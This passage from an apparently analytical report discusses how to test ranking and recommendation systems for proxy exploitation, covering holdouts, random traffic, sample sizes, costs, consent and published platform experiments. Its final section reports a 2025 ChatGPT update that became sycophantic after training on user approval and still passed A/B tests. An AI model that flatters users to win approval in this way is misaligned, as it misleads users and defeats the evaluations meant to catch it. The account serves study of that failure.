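Some of the change may have leaked into the control group through the shared model or through videos that became more popular. Luo and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and the app builds each person's profile mainly from that person's own viewing. This leakage would have narrowed the difference between the groups, so the researchers treat their estimates as lower bounds.

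A random slice could change a feed in the same way if its responses go into the training log, because the deployed policy would then shift during the test. This is another reason to keep the evaluation slice out of training.

### Matching the design to the route

No single design blocks every route, so the operator has to choose according to which kind of harm it suspects:

| Route | Usual effect on an ordinary user test | Design that blocks it | What the design misses |
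|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool of content | Hides differences in which items succeed | Split users and content together, as Su and colleagues did | How users would behave with the full catalogue |
| Shared training data | Hides the value of better data, and can reverse the result | Train each policy on its own data in groups of equal size, or randomize searches, as Musgrave and colleagues did | With separate data, changes in what creators make; with randomized searches, whether users return |
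| Creators responding to the majority's policy | Hides harm to supply and puts alternative policies at a disadvantage | Split creators and viewers together for long enough to see a response, or blend rankings, as Nandy and colleagues did | Changes that would happen only if most of the platform switched policy |
| Users influencing one another | Makes the groups more alike | Assign whole countries or communities, as in the experiment that Brennan and colleagues analyzed | Small effects, because there are few groups to compare |

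## What the tests cost and how large to make them

Every way of testing a ranking system gives some people rankings the deployed policy would not have chosen. If that policy is as good as it looks, those people get worse service. The operator therefore has to estimate the loss in advance and make the test large enough to produce a useful result.

### The direct cost

The fraction of clicks, or of any other measure, that a test gives up is

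direct cost = share of traffic × relative loss per exposure

If random choice among the model's top k items gets 20% fewer clicks than the deployed policy, using it on 1% of traffic reduces total clicks by 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%. If uniform random choice from the whole catalogue gets 90% fewer, the reduction is 0.9%.

These small percentages can be expensive on a large service. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) estimates that a platform with 292 billion video views a year earned 1.6 to 1.7 cents per view. At that rate, losing 0.2% of views would cost $9 million to $10 million a year, and losing 0.9% would cost $42 million to $45 million. The estimate divides the revenue of a whole business segment by the number of views, so the cost of losing one more view could be quite different.

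Clicks and revenue can also move in opposite directions. *Exploration with Model Uncertainty at Extreme Scale in Real-Time Bidding* (2022) describes a live test in which an advertising system raised its bids by random amounts. The click rate fell by 2.3%, but revenue rose by 3.2%. An operator should calculate the effect on each outcome it cares about separately.

The loss is much smaller when the alternatives are reasonable policies. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a system in which an adaptive policy chooses the number of ads for 90% of users, while the other 10% are in groups with fixed rules. The adaptive policy produced about 3% more conversions than always showing five ads. Even if the 10% had all been in the five-ad group, total conversions would have been only about 0.3% lower than with the adaptive policy for everyone.

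### Pricing exploration before it starts

The loss per exposure is hard to know before anyone has seen the random items. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (Yankov, Berkhin and Li, 2015) showed how Microsoft could estimate it from ordinary logs. Microsoft's map search suggested up to five places as people typed. The researchers simulated a version that showed only two. The first suggestion stayed in place, and an exploration policy filled the second slot with one of the suggestions that had actually appeared second to fifth. Because the log recorded which of the five each user had clicked, the researchers could count the clicks each policy would have gained or lost.

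One study tested versions of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. A version that tracked results by position lowered the click rate by 1.2% over 100,000 queries and by 0.3% over a million. A version that used the ranking model's scores raised it by 0.5% over a million queries, and one that used both scores and positions raised it by 0.8%. Exploration could gain more clicks than it lost because it corrected some of the model's mistakes.

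The simulation probably overstates the number of lost clicks because it ignores the extra clicks a suggestion gets from moving up the list. But it can estimate the effect only of swaps among five suggestions that the ranker already rated as good. The policies that raised the click rate are poor substitutes for a slice of randomized traffic, since they increasingly favor whatever gets clicks and so collect less data about items that score badly on the proxy.

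Human ratings can also be used to check a randomization scheme before running it. Before randomizing spelling corrections for a week in late 2013, Li and colleagues chose probabilities that did not severely lower a quality score based on judges' labels. They then collected about 15 million impressions from a small fraction of users.

### Who bears the loss

The same average loss can fall on users very differently. Take a service whose users each see 1,000 items a month, and random choices that get 20% fewer clicks:

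| | 1% of every user's items are random | 1% of users get only random items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items per affected user in a year | 120 | 12,000 |
| Loss of clicks for each affected user | 0.2% | 20% |
| Loss of clicks across the service | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Few people would notice ten weaker items a month, but a feed that is 20% worse for a year may drive people away. If a tenth of the held-out users left for good, the service would lose 0.1% of its users, a loss that the direct-cost formula leaves out.

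An operator that needs a holdout to measure retention can lose fewer clicks by choosing a milder alternative for the held-out users. For example, capping the dominant style might lower each held-out user's clicks by 1% instead of 20%.

Splitting users and content together gives people a worse experience even when both arms use the same policy, because each person has a smaller catalogue to see. Pinterest rejected such splits partly for this reason, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Snap in *The Price of Isolation*. They kept the policy unchanged and varied the share of creators whose content a fixed 10% of viewers could see. Cutting that share from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time by 12.3% for exploration content, meaning new content from accounts the viewer had no connection with. Completed stories fell by 19.0%. In a smaller split, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators,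 viewing time for exploration content was 29.8% lower.

Losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large. If 10% of viewers watch about 1% less, the service loses roughly 0.1% of its viewing time. The greater problem is that creator experiments usually measure exploration content, where the experiment's design can change results as much as the treatment does.

A larger platform may not avoid this loss. Shen and colleagues show that if the value of the best matches follows a power law with tail index α, an arm with a fraction p of the catalogue loses 1 − p^(1/α) of the value of the best match, whatever the catalogue's size. The 12.3% drop implies an α of about 15. With that α, each arm would need about 46% of the catalogue to keep the loss below 5%, so a two-arm test would use nearly all of it. With tails lighter than a power law, the loss shrinks as the catalogue grows, though sometimes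 very slowly.

### How many users a holdout needs

A holdout usually compares a small group with a very large one. Let p be the share of users with some outcome, such as paying for a subscription, and δ the smallest difference in that share that the operator wants to detect. The small group needs about

n ≈ 8p(1 − p) / δ²

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so the standard error of the small group's average is √(p(1 − p)/n). The other group is so large that it adds almost no noise. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach significance plus 0.84 to exceed that threshold four times out of five. Solving for n gives a small group of about 8p(1 − p)/d², where the 8 is 2.8² = 7.84 rounded up.

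With a baseline of 5% and a relative difference of 2%, δ is 0.1 percentage points. The small group needs 8 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 380,000 people, which is 1% of the users of a service with 38 million.

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for equal groups, which uses 16 instead of 8 because both groups add noise. Each group would then need 760,000 users, so a service with fewer than 1.52 million users could not detect this difference reliably even with an equal split. An equal split requires the fewest people in total, but *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) notes that companies typically keep the control group smaller to limit the loss from withholding the treatment.

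Rare outcomes require much larger groups. For an average, such as spending per user, the operator replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the outcome:

| Outcome | Small group for a 2% relative difference | For a 1% relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of users active in the final month | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% of users pay for a subscription | 380,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.5% of users ask for a refund | 4.0 million | 15.9 million |
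| Spending per user, with a standard deviation ten times the mean | 2.0 million | 8.0 million |

The test needs even more users if the operator reads the result before the change takes full effect. If a ranking change has reached only half of its final effect after a month, detecting it then requires four times as many users as detecting the final effect.

Counting sessions or impressions as if they came from different people makes the required test look smaller than it is. In an example from Zhou and colleagues at Apple, a test seemed to need one week on 10% of daily traffic, but it needed four weeks once they allowed for the similarity between one person's sessions. When an analyst reweights a log, the n in the formula is the effective sample size, which can be a small fraction of the number of rows.

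### When a small holdout tilts the result

The formula assumes that the group's average follows a bell curve. This is a poor assumption for outcomes such as spending, where most people spend little and a few spend a lot. In *Beyond Normality*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that many online metrics need hundreds of millions of observations before the standard test is reliable.

Unequal group sizes make this worse. If a small holdout happens to contain none of the biggest spenders, both its average and its measured variability will be low, so the low average will look more significant than it is. These distortions largely cancel when the groups are equal in size, but a small holdout produces too many false findings that the deployed policy is better, which is a dangerous error in a test for proxy exploitation.

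By Gong and colleagues' formula, the small group needs about 286 × (skewness)² users to keep the false-alarm rate on each side within half a percentage point of the intended 2.5%. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. An outcome that 5% of users have has a skewness of about 4 and needs only about 5,000 users, so the sample-size formula above is the stricter requirement in that case. A spending metric with a skewness of 100 would need nearly 3 million users. Gong and colleagues also provide a correction for the test's p-values when the sample is smaller.

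### Using earlier behavior to reduce the noise

People who were active before a test tend to be active during it. A method called CUPED uses this to remove some of the chance differences between groups. If the held-out users were slightly more active than average before the test, the analyst estimates how much of their lead during the test this explains and subtracts that amount.

*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) shows that the best adjustment for the earlier measurement multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between that measurement and the outcome. A correlation of 0.7 would cut the required holdout from 380,000 users to about 194,000, while a correlation of 0.3 would only cut it to about 346,000.

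According to *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025), many experiments have no earlier data or have data that barely correlate with the outcome. New users have no history, and last year's clicks may be poor predictors of who will ask for a refund. The adjustment also cannot use anything measured after assignment, because the policy may already have affected it.

A company interested only in profit may prefer a much smaller test, because a larger one gives a more reliable answer but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it. *Test & Roll* (2018) examines a retailer choosing whether to send catalogs to 100,000 customers. A conventional test to detect a 25% sales increase would put 7,822 people in the control group and 15,996 in the treatment group. In one version of the profit-maximizing calculation, which assumes that responses vary equally in both groups, the groups needed only 771 and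 1,949 people.

The same calculation gives a very small holdout when the company is already confident that its treatment works. Choosing the size this way is risky for a narrowed ranking system, because the company's confidence may come from the proxy being tested.

### Facebook's group without advertisements

Since 2013, Facebook has withheld almost all ads from a random group of users, about 0.5% of all users in 2022. It assigns people when they create an account, so members of the group have never had the usual ads, although they may see some in videos or on the web. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the group at about 14.5 million people. By the formula above, a test with a group that large could detect a relative difference of about 0.3% in an outcome that 5% of users have.

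Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report how much revenue Facebook gives up by withholding ads from 0.5% of its users. For every $100 billion of annual ad revenue, the cost would be about $500 million if those users were as valuable to advertisers as the average user. The actual cost is probably lower, because advertisers can spend some of the same money reaching other users.

In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, including 13,449 in the group without ads. They offered each person a randomly chosen payment, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. Respondents knew some offers were real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The median person without ads wanted $31.95, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The 95% interval for the difference ran from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher.

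People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. An operator who used time as the target outcome would have concluded that ads made the service noticeably worse, but the valuations showed no clear harm. However, the survey could reliably detect only differences of at least $3.18 a month, about 10% of the median valuation. Detecting a 2% difference would have required 1.3 million responses, about 25 times as many. A survey can therefore be too small to detect a difference of that size even when the holdout includes millions of people.

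The survey covered people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so it could have missed people whom ads had driven away. The two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that this was not a large problem.

An independent experiment, *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads raised active time by 6% over six weeks and did not measurably change how much people valued Facebook. When the extension instead replaced another group's targeted ads with ads meant for other people, active time eventually fell by 13%. People may therefore be more sensitive to how well a system selects ads than to how many it shows.

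### Engineering and delay

Sigerson and colleagues report that workshop participants said long holdouts take so much operational and engineering work that platforms usually reserve them for the most important changes. Engineers have to keep the old code working, test it with each new release and fix its faults. A company that holds back five features separately may have to support 32 combinations of old and new code.

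Holdouts also leave other teams with fewer users for their experiments, because people in a launch holdout cannot take part in tests of new features. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

Delaying a launch can cost more than serving random traffic. If a company postpones a change worth 0.5% of revenue for six months while it waits for a result, it gives up 0.25% of a year's revenue. It can avoid most of this loss by launching the change to 99% of users and withholding it from the rest. But if the change is harmful, it will affect those 99% until the result arrives.

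### Consent and harm

Held-out users usually don't know they are in a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this about Facebook's group without ads. Few people would object to seeing fewer ads, but other holdouts are harder to defend. Facebook's minimal integrity holdout, for example, left some users with weaker protection against clickbait for two years. Sigerson and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People spent more effort rewriting their searches, gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

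One argument for running holdouts without individual consent is that companies already change rankings for everyone without asking, while a randomized test exposes fewer people to an uncertain change and reveals whether it was harmful. If the operator doesn't know whether its policy is exploiting the proxy, the held-out users may get the better service. Telling them about the test could also change their behavior or lead some to leave the group, which would make the comparison less reliable.

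This argument is much weaker when the operator expects the held-out version to be worse. Operators don't need a test to learn that most people prefer relevant search results. Removing protection against scams or self-harm content would expose people to a known danger without giving them a chance to refuse, however valuable the evidence. A 1% holdout on a service with 38 million users could include thousands of children.

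Asking for consent is possible, but it makes tests smaller. The participants in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment chose to install the extension, and a university ethics board approved the study. More than 75% of each group remained after six weeks and more than half after 19 weeks. Splitting 1,810 people into four equal groups would put about 450 in each, enough to detect a difference of about nine percentage points in an outcome that half of them have. Volunteers may also differ from other users, although random assignment still makes comparisons among them fair.

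A reasonable compromise is to keep safety rules in place for everyone, exclude children and offer a general way to opt out of experiments. The operator should also decide in advance how much harm would end the test. People who opt out before assignment don't bias the comparison, but the result applies only to those who remain.

### When the test pays for itself

A test is worth its cost if proxy exploitation is likely enough and harmful enough. The break-even probability is

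cost of the test / (chance of detection × chance of acting × yearly harm × years the harm would otherwise last)

Consider an invented service with 38 million users. Five percent of them subscribe, bringing in $200 million a year. The operator plans a one-year test with these costs:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1% of users × 5% fewer subscriptions × $200 million | $0.1 million |
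| Random slice | 1% of traffic × 20% loss × $200 million | $0.4 million |
| Engineering | Estimate | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $1.0 million |

If the policy is exploiting its proxy and the service loses 2% of its subscriptions as a result, the harm is $4 million a year. Without a test, the operator expects the problem to last another two years. With 380,000 users, the holdout has an 80% chance of detecting the loss, and the operator thinks there is a 75% chance that managers would act on the result. If exploitation is real, the test would save an average of 0.80 × 0.75 × $4 million × 2 = $4.8 million, so it pays for itself when the probability of exploitation is above about 21%.

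The answer changes sharply with the size of the harm, because a smaller harm is both less costly and harder to detect:

| Subscriptions lost to exploitation | Chance of detection | Expected saving if exploitation is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | $8.9 million | 11% |
| 2% | 80% | $4.8 million | 21% |
| 1% | 29% | $0.9 million | The test never pays for itself |

The test is easier to justify for large services. A service ten times the size could use the same number of held-out users and random impressions, so the test would still cost about $1 million, but the savings would be ten times larger. The break-even probability for a 2% harm would therefore fall to about 2%.

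The operator controls the traffic shares and can estimate the engineering bill. A short pilot can measure the loss of clicks in the random slice, but assuming that revenue would fall equally is a guess. The 5% loss of subscriptions in the holdout is also a guess, and it would become a gain if the deployed policy were doing harm. The size and duration of that harm and the chance that managers would act are guesses too.

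The probability of exploitation is the hardest input to estimate. The 5% disagreement between early and later decisions at Netflix is a poor guide for a ranking system that has narrowed over years. The workshop participants also found little systematic evidence on how often effects change over time. An operator should therefore try a range of probabilities and count harm to users separately when it would not reduce subscriptions.

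## What published tests have found

Published experiments give some idea of how often a ranking system's early success is misleading. Some followed a single change long enough to compare its early and late effects, and others compared a whole ranking system with a plainer feed. Most of the results predate 2025. Several became public through leaked documents, books or company blogs that gave few details of the method.

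### When early and late results parted

Two industry workshops collected most of the well-known cases. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on the first, which had 18 participants, mostly from large platforms. Sigerson and colleagues added further cases from the second:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
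| Facebook removed several quality terms from some users' ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and "tabloid-style" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than the holdout's after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
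| Bing made its search results less relevant | More effort spent rewording searches | Fewer return visits |
| YouTube diversified its home page | More people watching each day | A larger gain as the test went on, over more than four months |

In its minimal integrity holdout, Facebook removed quality terms, which lower the score of posts that a classifier or human rater marks as poor. The terms against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads) mattered most. Without them, the feed followed predicted engagement more closely. Of these cases, this one most closely matches what proxy exploitation would produce, although Facebook measured activity rather than satisfaction.

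The evidence has gaps. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no size or margin of error for the later loss. Facebook also removed several terms at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from clickbait alone.

The YouTube demotion figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube had rewarded watch time in its ranking since 2012, so this test measured the proxy at both dates. Three weeks was too short to show even whether watch time would eventually rise or fall, and a team that stopped then would probably have dropped a change that later raised it. The result doesn't show whether viewers were more satisfied.

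In 2012 YouTube replaced its proxy, switching from maximizing clicks to maximizing a combination of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. The fall in clicks was predictable because the system gave them less weight. The rise in retention is more informative, but it rests on YouTube's own account.

Facebook's notification result comes from a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team. Choosing which alerts to send is similar to ranking a feed, because an extra alert may bring someone back today but make the next alert easier to ignore. A test lasting a few weeks would mostly measure the extra visits.

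Song, Shi and Fu (2013) ran the Bing test. If Bing had judged the change by the number of searches, the extra searches from people rewording their queries could have looked like growing interest.

The diversification test by Wilhelm and colleagues (2018) is the most relevant to narrowing. Diversification had a positive effect early on and a larger one later, so a short test would have led YouTube to the right decision but underestimated the benefit. The result suggests that the home page had been drawing fewer daily viewers than it could because it was too narrow, though a daily visit is only indirect evidence that people liked what they saw.

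### How often early decisions hold

Results from larger collections of experiments are more reassuring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared launch decisions at two weeks and two months across 200 Netflix tests and found 95% agreement, so the decisions differed in about ten tests. If the 200 were a random sample of a company's tests, the 95% interval for the rate of disagreement would run from about 3% to 9%.

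The disagreement rate could be much higher among changes that look worth launching. If 160 of the 200 tests gave no reason to launch at either date, all ten disagreements would fall among the other 40, a rate of 25%. But a disagreement need not be a reversal. A gain that is significant at two weeks and slightly too small to be significant at two months would count as a disagreement, even though the change did no harm.

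The Netflix comparison also stops at two months. Facebook's loss appeared somewhere between one month and two years after the company removed the quality terms, so its test might have looked like a success for early measurement if only the two-week and two-month decisions had been compared.

Kohavi and colleagues (2012) at Microsoft looked for reversals and "could not find a single experiment" in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Researchers at Google found that the short-run effect is usually a reasonable guide to the long-run effect, at least to its direction. Both companies run very large numbers of tests, so these findings are good evidence that large reversals are uncommon among ordinary product changes.

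However, Microsoft's standard would miss many smaller reversals. Suppose a change truly raises use by 0.4% after a month and lowers it by 0.4% after two years, and each reading has a standard error of 0.2%. Each reading has about a 52% chance of being significant. If the errors in the two readings are unrelated, both will be significant only 27% of the time. The chance is even lower if the errors tend to go in the same direction, as they often do when both readings include the same people.

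Most experiments also end too soon to show a late reversal. Sigerson and colleagues report that their participants put the typical duration between three days and three months. They also cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

### What the public record leaves out

Most participants in the 2026 workshop considered reversals rare. The participants thought the public literature probably overstates how common they are, because a reversal makes a more interesting story.

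Selective publication can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose companies ran 1,000 long tests and 20 reversed. If they published half of the reversals and 2% of the other tests, readers would see ten reversals among about 30 results, a rate of one third, when the true rate was 2%.

Selection inside companies can have the opposite effect. Teams usually stop tests that show very large effects in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop a change that looks bad. If a team abandons a change like YouTube's demotion because watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks, nobody will observe the later gain. A change that looks good usually goes to everyone, so nobody will observe a later loss unless the company keeps a holdout. Companies may therefore miss many reversals, even if they publish too many of the ones they find.

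The published cases may also overrepresent results that make companies look good. In three of them, a company made its product less pushy or less sensational, accepted an early loss and gained later. Companies have much more reason to publicize such a result than to announce that their main ranking system raised clicks for years while driving people away. The Facebook result that comes closest to the second kind became public through leaked documents and a journalist's book.

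The two workshop papers are also not independent evidence for these cases. They share four authors, and the 2026 paper takes its Facebook holdout and YouTube demotion figures from the 2025 published version of the earlier one, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*. The 0.4% reported in both papers is therefore a single result.

### Where reversals concentrate

The 2026 workshop participants identified some changes whose effects are more likely to reverse. In games, for example, charging players aggressively can raise revenue before it drives them away. The results of pricing tests can reverse because of when people buy. Suppose a lodging site raises the price of nights two months away. Bookings fall in the first weeks, but many of those nights can still sell later at the higher price. Le and Deng (2023) found that such timing could make short-run tests at Airbnb show an effect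 with the wrong sign.

Changes to content quality or relevance are the most important category for testing a narrowed ranker. Participants in the earlier workshop generally believed that many quality measures raise long-term retention, but they often found that quality was negatively related to predicted engagement. Adding a quality term will therefore usually reduce engagement at first, and its benefits will appear only if better content makes people stay.

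The negative relationship between engagement and quality is hard to confirm from a feed's own log. Suppose half of all posts are engaging, half are good, and the two qualities are unrelated. If a feed shows every post that has at least one of them, half of the engaging posts it shows will be good, but all of the unengaging ones will be. Engaging posts will look worse in the log, although they aren't worse overall. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, but say participants often had enough other evidence to infer that the negative relationship was real.

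Hard selection on a proxy should do the most damage among the posts with the highest reach, and some of Facebook's internal findings cover those posts. A 2020 analysis used surveys that asked whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were rated good less often than average and bad more often. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook released lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts. Between 60% and 80% of the posts on these lists failed basic checks, such as whether the content was original and the account had a named owner.

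These findings are consistent with proxy exploitation but do not prove it. Posts that reach millions also reach many people who dislike the subject, which could lower the posts' ratings. A copied joke from an anonymous account may still be what someone wants to see.

### Whole ranking systems against plain feeds

Several platforms told the earlier workshop that they keep some users on feeds ordered mainly by time. Those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to remain active, and these differences lasted months or years. This is substantial evidence for ranking, because if engagement ranking only traded future use for present clicks, the users without it should eventually have been more likely to stay.

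The published figures are mostly about time and impressions:

| Platform | Plain feed | Use, compared with the ranked feed | Low-quality content, compared with the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Semi-chronological | Time down 3% after ten days and still falling | Not reported |
| Facebook, 2020 | Semi-chronological, for three months | Time down 20% on average | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions up 70% |
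| Instagram, 2020 | Semi-chronological, for three months | Time down 10% on average | Share of "untrustworthy" impressions up 20% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Chronological, for years | About 38% fewer impressions a day | Rate of "marginally abusive" impressions up about 8% |

The companies' ranking systems included quality terms as well as engagement terms, and the quality terms could explain why the ranked feeds had less low-quality content than the plain feeds. The difference therefore doesn't establish that ranking by engagement improves quality. The plain feeds also weren't purely chronological, since they usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules.

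People can also see less bad content in total even when it makes up a larger share of what they see. If Twitter's 8% refers to the share of impressions, people in the chronological group saw about a third fewer marginally abusive tweets a day, because 0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67. Which figure matters depends on whether the operator cares more about the quality of each visit or the total amount of abuse people see.

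All of these tests changed the feed only for viewers, so they leave out how creators would respond if everyone had a plain feed.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) also used Twitter's chronological group. It compared the ranked feed with the feeds of nearly two million daily active accounts in that group and found that ranking amplified the political right more than the left. Such a large group can reveal small differences in who gets seen, but political exposure doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted.

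### Asking people about individual posts

The 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring the target outcome. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The answers counted as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Overall, tweets chosen by the engagement ranking scored slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ones the ranking chose scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones.

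The ranking therefore seems to have served people a little better overall but worse on politics. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed the problem with political tweets, which on their own would have made the ranking look worse than it was. The overall gain was small for a system that substantially increased use, although a rise in viewing and a survey score have no common scale.

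The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Each answered questions about roughly 20 tweets, which may have led to tired or careless answers. The audit also covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether people who disliked the political tweets later used Twitter less.

A more recent audit suggests that the problem continued after Twitter became X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users who filled out a questionnaire about their values. A browser extension collected both their ranked feed and the feed of accounts they followed. The ranking tended to amplify posts that conflicted with their stated values.

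Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, pointed to the weight the ranking gives to replies, which make up less than 7% of interactions. People often reply to a post because it angers them, and the system learns to show them more posts like it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause. He said in August 2026 that X had since boosted the predictor 15-fold for friends' posts, and that this had greatly reduced the problem.

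This is an unusually clear account of how a proxy goes wrong, because someone who worked on the system confirmed the mechanism. Bier gave no comparison group, so his claim about the improvement still needs testing. The audit also measured agreement with people's values, but some people may want to see views they oppose.

### Asking people about the whole service

Surveys about individual posts can show changes that surveys about a whole service miss. In 2022, Facebook tested a ranking term that predicted dislikes, based on signals such as clicks on the X that dismisses a post. The proportion of posts people rated as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the amount of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. The survey answers were separate from the signal Facebook added to the ranking, so they are reasonably independent evidence that the feed improved.

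Overall satisfaction hardly moves, even after major ranking changes. Facebook redesigned its ranking in 2018 to favor what it called meaningful social interactions. In a holdout test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. If 30% of people normally gave that answer, the gain would be 0.15 percentage points, and a test with two equal groups would need about 1.5 million answers from each to detect it reliably.

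Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. A larger benefit or harm to the average user was therefore unlikely, at least within six months. But a small group could have been badly affected without changing the average much.

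According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A small survey that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a ranking system is harmless. The workshop participants found narrower questions more useful. For example, a platform can more easily reduce unwanted messages to teenagers than raise their general well-being.

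They also believed that ranking by predicted survey answers could improve retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. Meta's later test of predicted return visits provided some evidence, but it covered only two weeks.

### Turning a ranking system on and off

Switching the ranking off may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. They worked without the company's help and paid participants to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in both directions.

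Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. After the experiment, 82% of those who switched were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also moved political opinions to the right on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Among people who started with the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on engagement or political opinions.

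The researchers found that a likely reason was that people who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

Past recommendations can seriously bias any holdout that takes existing users off a ranking system. If a person found half of the accounts she follows through recommendations, a newest-first feed will still reflect the ranking's choices, so the comparison will understate the ranking's effect, whether good or bad. Facebook avoids this problem in its group without ads by assigning people when they create their accounts.

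Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from everyone else in ways that affected how they responded. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, and the result did not change, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. They also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had used the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

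The study's main outcomes were political, but it also measured life satisfaction. Switching on the ranking lowered well-being by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of about 0.10. That range includes effects larger than most ranking experiments find, so the result doesn't show that the ranking left well-being unchanged.

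### A more diverse feed on Bluesky

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a diversified feed that gave less weight to politically extreme users.

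Northwestern University (2026), where several of the researchers work, reports that the engagement-based feed amplified toxic political posts and posts that appealed to group loyalty, morality and emotion. The diversified feed reduced this amplification without making the overall experience worse, and another Northwestern account describes it as more enjoyable. Enjoyment is much closer to the target outcome than political exposure is. The result suggests that an operator can diversify a feed without making people like it less.

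The study can't show whether people would have chosen to stay, because participants had agreed to use Bluesky for the full eight weeks. The plan, which referees reviewed before the experiment, asked participants to log in at least twice a day and interact with something at least once. These rules make it easier to compare how people respond to the same amount of exposure, but they suppress the differences in return visits that an operator would want to measure.

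The referees of Brady and colleagues' plan also doubted how well the results would apply to ordinary social media. Participants would join a small network under anonymous names, without their friends or families. The researchers would build the engagement ranking themselves, so it might not behave like a commercial system with years of data on each user. The diversified feed also differed from a simple cap on repeated content. It gave less weight to extreme users, so it may have improved the feed mainly by removing unpleasant posts, and a wider choice of cooking videos might not have the same effect.

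### A chatbot update that passed its tests

Sigerson and colleagues point out that chatbots may present a similar problem, where the change would be to the language model or its instructions rather than to the ranking. A chatbot that learns from users' approval could settle into a flattering style, just as a feed settles on clickbait.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

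The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so at least some of the evidence for the update came from the same kind of approval that OpenAI had trained the model to get.

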